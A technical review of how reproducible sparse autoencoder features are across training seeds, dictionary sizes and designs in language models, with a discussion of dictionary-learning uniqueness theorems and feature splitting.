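All of these are TopK SAEs. The three residual-stream studies are all consistent with two runs sharing about three-quarters of their decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower. Their stricter rule probably explains only part of the gap, because encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their runs, so a latent that passed one test usually did well on the other. They also used larger dictionaries and studied a different part of the network. They found more overlap in MLPs than in the residual stream for GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not for Pythia, the source of the 42 percent figure.

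Agreement can be much lower outside language models. *PhysSAE* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched features in networks that solve physical equations. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what similarity to expect by chance.

Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the runs easier to match. Two laboratories working independently would also shuffle the data differently, so their SAEs may share fewer features than these results suggest.

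### Training length

Agreement between runs increases with training, but it takes much longer to develop than good reconstruction. Liu saw this most clearly in the small transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, when the decoder directions of different runs were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stops training when the error levels off may therefore stop before the features have formed.

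Language models show a similar delay. Lim and colleagues saved their SAEs at six points in training, between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, 15 percent matched in both at the first point and 76 percent at the last. This share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

More training does not remove all of the disagreement between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* followed the GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off near 8 percent, while the share of stable latents kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The later gains came mostly from latents that already reappeared some of the time. Too little training therefore cannot fully explain seed dependence, at least for this design.

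Ghosh and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how the share of matching latents changes with the amount of training data, although they may not have measured seed dependence at all. They compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2 percent after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good as the reference's after 5 million tokens. Across the BatchTopK settings, the SAEs trained on that amount scored on average only 0.007 below the reference, on a scale where 1 means that the language model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation.

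The paper states that only the amount or selection of data varied within each comparison, and its description of the training setup doesn't mention a change of seed. Given this and the identical index numbers noted earlier, the runs very likely started from the same weights. If so, the rise from 2 to 29 percent shows a dictionary getting closer to its own later state as it trains on more data, and runs with different seeds would probably have agreed less at each stage. The comparison is also between a short run and a long one, so it doesn't measure how much two SAEs that both stopped at 50 million tokens would agree.

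However, training length does not explain the differences between studies. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues, and still found less agreement between runs.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose varied the number of latents on Pythia 160M, holding the other settings fixed, and found that both the shared fraction and the average cosine fell as the dictionary grew. From this and the Llama result, they concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The Llama comparison is weak evidence about dictionary size because the language model and the training text also changed.

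Later results on dictionary size are mixed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports results for three dictionary sizes at three layers in each of three language models. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases and rose in two. It fell at all three Gemma 2 2B layers, for example from 68 to 51 percent at layer 18. In Pythia 160M, it rose from 42 to 63 percent at layer 4 but fell from 51 to 32 percent at layer 7, where the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 percent. Such different results three layers apart are evidence against a general rule relating dictionary size to stability.

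Part of the width effect may come from too little training. A TopK SAE with k = 64 and 16,384 latents uses each latent on 0.39 percent of tokens on average. With 65,536 latents the average drops to 0.10 percent, so each latent gets a quarter as many examples from the same data. Liu's results support this explanation. On Pythia 410M, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they make substantial use of. With enough training, runs reached a similar level of agreement at all sizes, although at first they had seemed to stop agreeing beyond a certain size. Liu tested only one layer of one model, but the result shows that comparing widths at a fixed number of tokens can make a dictionary that only needs more training look like one that would never become reproducible.

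### Number of active latents

The evidence on k is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they let more latents fire on each token. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 percent and raised the unstable share from 5 to 12 percent. It also improved reconstruction, raising explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE captures) from 0.862 to 0.902. Researchers who choose k by reconstruction alone will therefore tend to get less reproducible features.

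Lim and colleagues found that far fewer latents were stable at high k. After 1 billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56 percent at k = 128, but only 3 percent at k = 256. At k = 256, 69 percent of latents never fired, and only about 16 percent of the live ones were stable. Pythia 70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 256 can use half as many directions as there are dimensions for every token. This limit is so loose that it hardly restricts which directions the SAE can use.

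Song and colleagues tried six values of k from 20 to 640 and got the highest agreement at k = 20 on Pythia 160M but at k = 80 on Gemma 2 2B, so a smaller k is not always better. They argue that too small a k forces an SAE to merge or drop features, while too large a k lets it use any of several near-duplicates. In synthetic data with eight active features per input, recovery of the true dictionary peaked at k = 8 and fell steeply at smaller k and gently at larger k. The test used only eight dimensions, where random directions already match fairly well, so it illustrates the argument but is a weak guide to the right k for a language model.

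### Layer and firing frequency

In GPT-2, later layers give more reproducible features. With 16,384 latents, the share of unstable features was 22 percent at layer 4, 8 percent at layer 7 and 3 percent at layer 10. The share is smaller in Gemma 2 2B but also falls, from 4 percent at layer 7 to 0.5 percent at layer 18. Pythia 160M does not follow this trend consistently. In Pythia's MLPs, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less overlap in the early layers and the last layer.

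Latents that fire often are more reproducible on average. In the 96-run study, stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Song and colleagues sorted the matched latents of two Pythia runs by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
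| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A lack of examples may explain why SAEs learn rare features less consistently. A latent that fires 2.4 times per million tokens would fire only 1,200 times in the 500 million tokens of training. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data, where they could set the feature frequencies. An SAE with 1,000 latents learned common features more consistently than rare ones. The relationship was weak in an SAE with only 80 latents trained on the same data, since its dictionary had room for little beyond the most common features.

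Still, how often a latent fires is a poor guide to whether it will appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but a sizeable number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents that appeared in every run.

Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency separates stable from unstable latents using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2.

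This is consistent with Song and colleagues' table, because Lim and colleagues excluded any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. That removes the two rarest groups in the table, where frequency makes the largest difference. Five-sixths of the latents in the table belong to the next two groups, whose average cosines differ by only 0.05, while the standard deviation within each group is 0.16 to 0.21. Very rare latents clearly match less well across runs, but frequency is a weak predictor of how well most latents in a dictionary match.

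Crowding was a better predictor. It is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It scored 0.82 alone, and a classifier that combined it with frequency and four other statistics from a single run reached 0.87. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated directions. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the second-best matches did not. This suggests that latents in crowded regions were not passing the cutoff by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart.

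### Are ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs?

The choice of design is where the evidence conflicts most. Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2 and found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found an advantage for ReLU on GPT-2, and gives the sparsity and reconstruction quality of each SAE:

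| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Song and colleagues got the reverse order. They trained seven designs on two language models and kept the setting of each that gave the highest PW-MCC. These are the results for five of them:

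| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The two tables are roughly consistent for TopK, since an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 is compatible with a mean reappearance rate of 75 percent. They conflict on ReLU, where runs agreed very well in one study and very badly in the other, and this difference needs explaining.

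**Sparsity and reconstruction.** Neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality alone explains ReLU's lead on GPT-2. When both had about 60 active latents, ReLU was far more stable than TopK but reconstructed worse. Poor reconstruction may contribute to ReLU's stability, but it does not account for all of it, because ReLU still led by 76 to 62 percent when the two had nearly the same explained variance (0.856 for ReLU with 91 active latents and 0.862 for TopK with 32). JumpReLU was also more stable than TopK when both had an explained variance of 0.902.

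Song and colleagues did not match sparsity between designs. Their best ReLU setting on Gemma used a penalty of 0.03 and probably had far more active latents than their best TopK SAE, which had 80. Ghosh and colleagues used the same layer of Gemma and the same list of penalties, and their SAEs with 16,384 latents had about 1,290 active latents at a penalty of 0.012 and 914 at 0.015. Having more active latents is associated with lower stability in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, so Song and colleagues' ranking of the designs may partly reflect differences in sparsity. Nobody has rerun their comparison at equal sparsity to test this.

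**Rare and dead latents.** Song and colleagues found that, on Pythia, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead and very rare latents than TopK and Gated SAEs, and that these latents lowered the average score. It is unclear how much of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs they explain. If the healthy ReLU latents had matched as well as TopK latents, at 0.82, and the rest only at the chance level of about 0.15, the rest would have to make up about half the dictionary to bring the average down to 0.47. Recomputing the scores for live latents alone would show how much of the gap remains. The GPT-2 runs used an additional loss that trains dead latents, which may have prevented this problem.

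**Tuning.** The results of comparing each design at its most consistent setting depend on the range of settings tried. On Pythia, ReLU was most consistent at the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried and TopK at the smallest k, so either might have improved further outside the range. Tuning cannot easily explain ReLU's success on GPT-2, where halving k from 64 to 32 raised TopK's stability by only 10 points and left it well behind ReLU.

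The difference between the two metrics does not explain ReLU's low score either. On GPT-2, 81 percent of ReLU latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of runs. Those latents alone contribute at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54 to the average cosine, which is more than the 0.47 that Song and colleagues report for the whole dictionary on Pythia.

The metric can still change which design scores higher. At a cutoff of 0.7, Ghosh and colleagues found more shared latents for ReLU than for BatchTopK on all three of their language models. On Qwen3-8B, after 50 million tokens, ReLU shared 30 percent and BatchTopK 18 percent. At a cutoff of 0.5, the order reversed, with 41 percent for ReLU and 49 percent for BatchTopK. ReLU had more close matches, while BatchTopK had more moderate ones, and an average such as PW-MCC counts both. But in the 96-run study, the order of the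 designs stayed the same at every cutoff. The Qwen figures are only indirect evidence, because those runs probably shared a seed.

The seed comparisons that favour ReLU all used GPT-2, as did the earlier studies by Braun and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues that found high agreement. Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In their results, JumpReLU ranked near the bottom on Pythia but level with BatchTopK on Gemma, which shows that the language model, or the settings that go with it, can matter a great deal. None of these studies was designed to test whether ReLU SAEs are unusually reproducible on GPT-2.

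The proposed mechanisms are even less certain. In the 2026 version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push one latent out of the top k and let another in, which could create additional local optima, but they did not test this idea. JumpReLU doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also jumps at its threshold but was more stable than TopK on GPT-2. The GPT-2 study points instead to the fixed number of active latents. TopK and BatchTopK apply that limit differently, yet their stability was almost identical.

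Song and colleagues expect TopK to do well because a fixed number of active latents fits the conditions under which theory guarantees a unique dictionary. In their synthetic test, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU. But they set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. One could test this dispute directly by training both designs on GPT-2 and Pythia with the same treatment of dead latents, then comparing them at equal sparsity and again at equal explained variance.

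## When is there only one right dictionary?

The uniqueness theorems that Song and colleagues rely on come from dictionary learning, an older field that studies when the directions that generated a dataset can be recovered from it. When there are more directions than dimensions, recovering them requires the codes (the lists of latent activations) to be sparse.

With the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the toy activation (3, 4) can be written as 3d₁ + 4d₂, 5d₃, 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃, or infinitely many other mixtures. The dictionary is also arbitrary. If the strengths can be positive or negative, any other three directions that span the plane can rebuild every activation exactly.

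Now suppose that every activation lies along d₁, d₂ or d₃, and that only one latent may fire at a time. Each of these directions then needs its own latent, so an SAE with three latents must learn all three, in some order. If two latents could fire at once, the SAE could learn other directions instead, because any two different directions in the plane can together produce every point in it.

### The spark condition

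For larger k, the dictionary needs a property called the spark condition. Two different codes with at most k active latents must never give the same activation:

if Df = Df′, and f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then f = f′

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. Different codes with at most k active latents always give different activations exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent.

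The four directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a spark of 4. Any three of them are independent, but all four together are not, because the first two add up to (1, 1, 1) and so do the last two. A spark of 4 is enough to make codes unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where the activation (1, 1, 1) has two equally good codes.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the condition only if 2k is at most n. Some of the SAEs in the previous section exceed or just meet this limit. Song and colleagues tried k = 640 on Pythia 160M, which has 768 dimensions and so a limit of k = 384. Lim and colleagues found almost no stable latents at k = 256 in 512 dimensions, the largest k that the limit allows.

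*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that, below the limit, directions drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability one. But a learned dictionary is not random, and checking a particular one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes a common substitute, which is to check that no two directions are too similar. Even at its loosest, this check requires every pair to have an absolute cosine below 0.016 when k = 64. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically fail it, because their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036.

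### The uniqueness theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the right set of sparse activations determines any dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. Then there are

N = k × C(m, k)²

codes f₁, …, f_N, each with at most k nonzero entries, that work for every such dictionary D with m directions. If another dictionary D′ of the same size rebuilds all the activations Dfᵢ exactly, using codes f′ᵢ that also have at most k nonzero entries, then

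D′ = DPΛ and f′ᵢ = Λ⁻¹Pᵀfᵢ

where P and Λ reorder and rescale the latents, as in Song and colleagues' definition of equivalent dictionaries. The rival D′ does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself.

In the proof, the N activations include k × C(m, k) examples for every set of k latents in D. D′ has only C(m, k) such sets, so at least k of those examples must share the same set in D′. These k examples span a k-dimensional subspace, so the corresponding k directions in D and k directions in D′ span the same subspace. Intersecting the subspaces for different sets isolates single directions. With k = 2, the plane spanned by "cat" and "red" meets the plane spanned by "cat" and "loud" only along "cat".

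The guarantee requires 200 activations for five directions with k = 2, but at least 10^360 for 16,384 directions with k = 64. Hillar and Sommer also proved a version for random codes that requires only (k + 1) × C(m, k) examples, which is still at least 10^180 in the larger case. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data.

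### Applying the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. Each SAE must use at most k latents per input, which TopK guarantees. It must have near-zero reconstruction error on data that include the N examples. And its encoder must recover any sparse code f from the activation that the decoder produces from f.

The round trip is useful because it implies the spark condition. If the condition failed, two different codes f and f′ would give the same activation. The encoder returns only one code for each activation, so it would fail to recover at least one of them.

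Researchers can measure reconstruction error and test the round trip on samples, but they cannot verify that the data contain the examples the proof requires. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language-model activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not a formal guarantee. Their proof also uses an encoder that can return negative strengths, whereas TopK SAEs usually apply a ReLU first.

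### Sparse data and exact reconstruction

A TopK SAE's codes are always sparse, but the theorem also requires the activations to be exact sums of k directions. Nobody knows whether a language model uses a fixed number of variables per token, or whether its activations are sums of this kind. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. If that description is right, a finite dictionary will always leave some error.

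Real SAEs have sizable reconstruction errors. In the 96-run study, the GPT-2 TopK SAEs with k = 64 left about 11 percent of the variation unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. If another dictionary of the right size reconstructs every activation to within a distance ε, each true direction lies within C × ε of one of that dictionary's directions, after rescaling. The constant C depends on the true dictionary and the codes, and the guarantee holds only if ε is small enough.

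They illustrate the need for a limit on reconstruction error with two perpendicular features of length 1 that never occur together. A vector halfway between them reconstructs either one with an error of 0.71. If that much error is acceptable, one latent can replace both features, and the true dictionary is no longer the only solution. None of these papers calculates the limit for an SAE trained on a language model, so it is unknown whether an 11 percent error is small enough.

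### Enough combinations of features

The proof tells features apart by comparing the different combinations in which they appear. Garfinkle and Hillar reduced the number of combinations that must appear in the data from C(m, k) to m, and in special cases to even fewer, although each one must then appear very many times. But no number of combinations is enough if two features always occur together.

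Topics and subtopics have exactly this problem. "Jazz" may never be active without "music". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that the directions are then not unique. Let a be the direction for music and b the direction for jazz. A text with strengths 2 and 1 can be written in two ways:

2a + 1b = 2.5a + 1(b − 0.5a)

In general, we can subtract any nonnegative multiple of a from b, as long as the music latent fires more strongly to compensate. This changes neither the number of latents nor which texts each one fires on. If a and b are perpendicular, the two jazz directions in this example have a cosine of 0.89. Subtracting 1.1a instead of 0.5a would lower it to 0.67. With the usual cutoff of 0.7, a comparison of two runs could therefore count their jazz latents as orphans even though both fire on the same inputs.

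### Finding the right code

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE's encoder can choose the wrong latents when their directions overlap. The encoder chooses in one step, by multiplying the activation by a matrix and keeping the k largest results. Let d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and suppose the activation is 3d₁ + d₂ = (3, 1, 0). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, it computes 3 for d₁, 1 for d₂ and 2.4 for d₃. With k = 2, it keeps d₁ and d₃ instead of d₁ and d₂.

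Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this mistake by working in several steps. It picks the best match, d₁, and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then picks d₂, the best match for the remainder. A better encoder matrix would also solve this example, because there are only as many directions as dimensions. In an overcomplete dictionary, no encoder matrix can cancel all the interference, because ED would have to equal the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, and the rank of ED cannot exceed n.

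*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* compares a one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The synthetic data combine 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary elements, and code overlap is the fraction of active latents that two runs share.

| Data | Encoder | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap |
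|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One step | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia 160M | One step | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia 160M | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | One step | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | Five steps | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

In the synthetic data, the one-step encoder was clearly the obstacle. Applying orthogonal matching pursuit to the same learned dictionaries raised the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.913, and the five-step encoder made the runs almost identical. On real activations, the five-step encoder also reduced the error, but the runs agreed less. The researchers conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, although they acknowledge that 4,096 latents may be too few. The pattern could also arise if several dictionaries fit real activations about equally well.

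A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes either. The paper proves that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reach the same error with different active latents. The construction places four directions in one plane, so one pair can always replace the other. For example, (3, 4) is 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), but it is also about 1.33(1, 0.5) + 3.33(0.5, 1). The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the one in the proof has all its directions in a k-dimensional subspace, which is unlikely in a trained SAE.

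### Reaching the best solution

Even when one dictionary is best, training may not reach it. Suppose the data contain cats, dogs and cars, with similar directions for cats and dogs, and an SAE has three latents but can use only one at a time. Its starting weights might lead one latent to settle halfway between cats and dogs, while the other two share the cars. Moving the middle latent toward cats would then hurt the reconstruction of dogs more than it helped that of cats. Using one of the car latents for dogs would be better, but neither fires on dogs, so training doesn't move either one toward them. The SAE is stuck in a local optimum, and another seed might have led to a different one.

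Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. Random directions satisfy the spark condition with high probability. A standard TopK-style SAE with exactly 100 latents and the correct k matched the true directions with an average cosine of only 0.479. Standard training missed a better dictionary, since an SAE of the same size with a modified training loss matched the true directions at 0.814 and had a reconstruction error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0257 for the standard SAE.

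Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any algorithm that rebuilds the data with sparse codes, but they explicitly leave open whether a given algorithm will do so.

### What the newer theorems assume

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to a guarantee for practical SAEs. It replaces the spark condition with a requirement that decoding roughly preserve the length of a code:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

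The spark condition requires only linear independence, so two nearly parallel directions can pass it. Requiring a small δ excludes them when they are active together. This requirement applies only to sets of latents active on either of two inputs drawn independently from the data, so it can be tested on samples.

The paper proves that two SAEs that meet this requirement must have nearly matching dictionaries and codes if their reconstruction error is low enough and the data are varied enough. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the error does. "Varied enough" means, among other things, that each feature is sometimes the only one that two inputs share. A jazz feature that never occurs without music violates this assumption.

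While formalising the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the researchers found that another of their assumptions was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the strengths of each set of active latents to fill some region of k-dimensional space rather than a thin slice of it. They argue that real data would violate this only in unusual cases, but they have not formalised that argument.

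Several gaps remain between this theorem and a real SAE. The theorem assumes low error without proving that training will achieve it, and the paper does not calculate how closely two dictionaries must match at the errors in the table. In practice, the researchers measure the average deviation from length preservation, while δ bounds the worst case. They also state that the result does not prove that an SAE has found the network's true variables, or that it would remain stable on data unlike its training data.

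Ghosh and colleagues prove a result that sounds stronger. They compare an SAE trained on N activations with one trained on a fixed random fraction of them, and show that the two sets of features converge as N grows. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
- Training approaches the best solution for its sample.
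- All the best solutions for the full distribution have the same features, up to their order.

The last assumption is identifiability itself. The conclusion then follows quickly, because both SAEs approach a best solution and there is only one set of features to find. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that less data would be enough if the dictionary were unique and training could find it, but no evidence that either condition holds.

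### Dictionaries of the wrong size

The original theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of directions, but nobody knows how many directions a language model uses. Garfinkle and Hillar show that part of the guarantee still holds if the learned dictionary is too wide. For k of 2 or more, each surplus latent lowers the number of true directions guaranteed to be recovered by at least one. With 80 true directions and 100 latents, their result guarantees recovery of at most 60. With 160 latents it guarantees none, although an SAE may still recover them.

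Peng and colleagues consider rivals of any size. Suppose an exact dictionary has M directions and uses at most K of them per input. It must satisfy a more robust form of the spark condition, and its features must be rich. Richness means that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Let a rival that satisfies the same robust condition have M′ directions, use at most K′ per input, and rebuild every activation exactly. Their Theorem 1 implies that:

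- K′ cannot be smaller than K.
- If M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are identical up to order.
- If M′ is smaller than M, then K′ is at least 2K.

The proof shows that whenever K′ is below 2K, each direction in the original dictionary can be paired with a different direction in the exact rival, so the rival cannot be smaller. If the original uses at most 32 features per input, a smaller exact rival must therefore use at least 64 on some inputs.

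Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word keeps descriptions short until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" would also make a two-word vocabulary, but would describe the lone tree in one word instead of two.

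The theorem does not rule out larger alternative dictionaries that use K or more features, so it does not show that an over-wide SAE's dictionary is unique. Its richness condition is also very demanding because it requires every combination of K features, including jazz without music. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be evidence against the premise that such a dictionary exists, and they test the theory's consequences separately on SAEs of different sizes.

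### Recovery and agreement in synthetic data

Synthetic data make it possible to measure recovery of the true directions and agreement between runs separately. Song and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report these average matched cosines:

| Study and design | True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Similar |
| Song and colleagues, ReLU | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | Similar |
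| Song and colleagues, TopK, too wide | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues, TopK, too narrow | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues, TopK | 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The matched TopK result of 0.97 fits the theory well. The SAE used the correct k, and the data had eight dimensions and three active features per input, so the spark condition could hold. The ReLU SAE reached 0.72 during training and then fell back to 0.63. In eight dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of 16 others, so 0.63 may be no better than chance. Wang and colleagues' much lower TopK score shows that matching the size and k is not enough when the problem is larger and some features are more common than others.

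The too-wide SAEs agreed less with one another than with the true features, partly because the agreement score covers all 160 latents, while the recovery score covers only the 80 that best match the 80 true features. If the best 80 pairs agreed at 0.95, the other 80 would have to average 0.59 for the overall agreement to be 0.77.

Similarity to the true features stayed high well beyond the first 80 latents, so the spare latents are mostly near-duplicates. One run may learn three versions of "cat" and one of "dog", and another may learn the reverse. Both runs have recovered both features, but one-to-one matching has to pair the surplus cat latents with the surplus dog latents.

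Small errors also add up when two runs are compared. A latent with a cosine of 0.95 to its true direction is off by about 18 degrees. Two such latents from different runs can be up to 36 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.80. If their errors are independent, the expected cosine is about 0.95², or 0.90. Wang and colleagues' modified SAE fits this rule closely. It scored 0.814 against the ground truth and 0.664 between runs, and 0.814² is 0.663.

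Their standard SAE, by contrast, agreed across runs more than the rule predicts. With a recovery of 0.48, independent errors would give an agreement of about 0.23, but the runs agreed at 0.57. The runs must have made many of the same mistakes, perhaps by blending common features that often occur together. Agreement between seeds can therefore exceed recovery of the true features, so a moderately high agreement score does not show that the shared features are correct.

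An SAE with 80 latents for 800 features has to omit or merge most of the features, and different runs can omit or merge different ones. Recovery of 0.75 may also overstate how well the SAE found the features. In a nearly identical test in 20 dimensions, recovery was 0.74, but a random direction would have an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 features.

A single SAE can be too wide for some topics and too narrow for others. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of latents for each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group would get about 36 of the SAE's 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two. In a much wider SAE, the common groups could have several latents per feature while the rare ones still had too few.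 Widening a dictionary could then make its rare features more reproducible and its common ones less so.

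## Do features survive a change of size, data or model?

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed share a network, training data and a dictionary size. They may agree because the network contains the features they found, or because these shared conditions lead both to the same result. For example, a latent might appear in every run only because a dictionary of that size has room for just one broad latent on its topic. Changing the dictionary size, the data or the network tests such explanations.

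How many features should recur depends on which of the three changes. A larger dictionary has room for everything a smaller one learned, so features that belong to the network should still be there. An SAE trained on different text may miss features that are too rare in that text to learn, but it should find the ones that are common in both texts. A second network may never have learned the same features, so a mismatch between networks is weak evidence against either dictionary, though a match is good evidence that a feature is not a quirk of one network.

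### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. In a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers identified what the third detected from its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Some latents merged as others split, so the latents of successive sizes did not form a neat tree.

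In absorption, a broad latent survives but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a narrower latent fires in its place. Peng and colleagues' SAE with 2,048 latents had one for words that begin with "a". It fired on all the words that begin with "ah", but on only 24 percent of those with "ab", 34 percent with "ap" and 39 percent with "as". These three groups had their own latents, whose directions each included some of the "a" direction. A single latent could then represent both the first letter and the two-letter prefix, which leaves room for another among the k that may fire.

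Comparing decoder directions can miss absorption. The smaller SAE's "a" latent has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.92 with the "a" latent of an SAE 64 times larger, so the two would count as the same feature under the usual cutoff of 0.7. But the larger SAE's latent fires on at least 93 percent of the words in every group, while the smaller SAE's latent misses most of the words in three of the four groups.

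### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented the latent's information, which is now added to the reconstruction twice. They call this a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the small SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

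Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to lower the error and those above 0.7 tended to raise it. On Gemma 2 2B the threshold was 0.4, so a cosine of 0.7 does not mean the same thing for every pair of SAEs.

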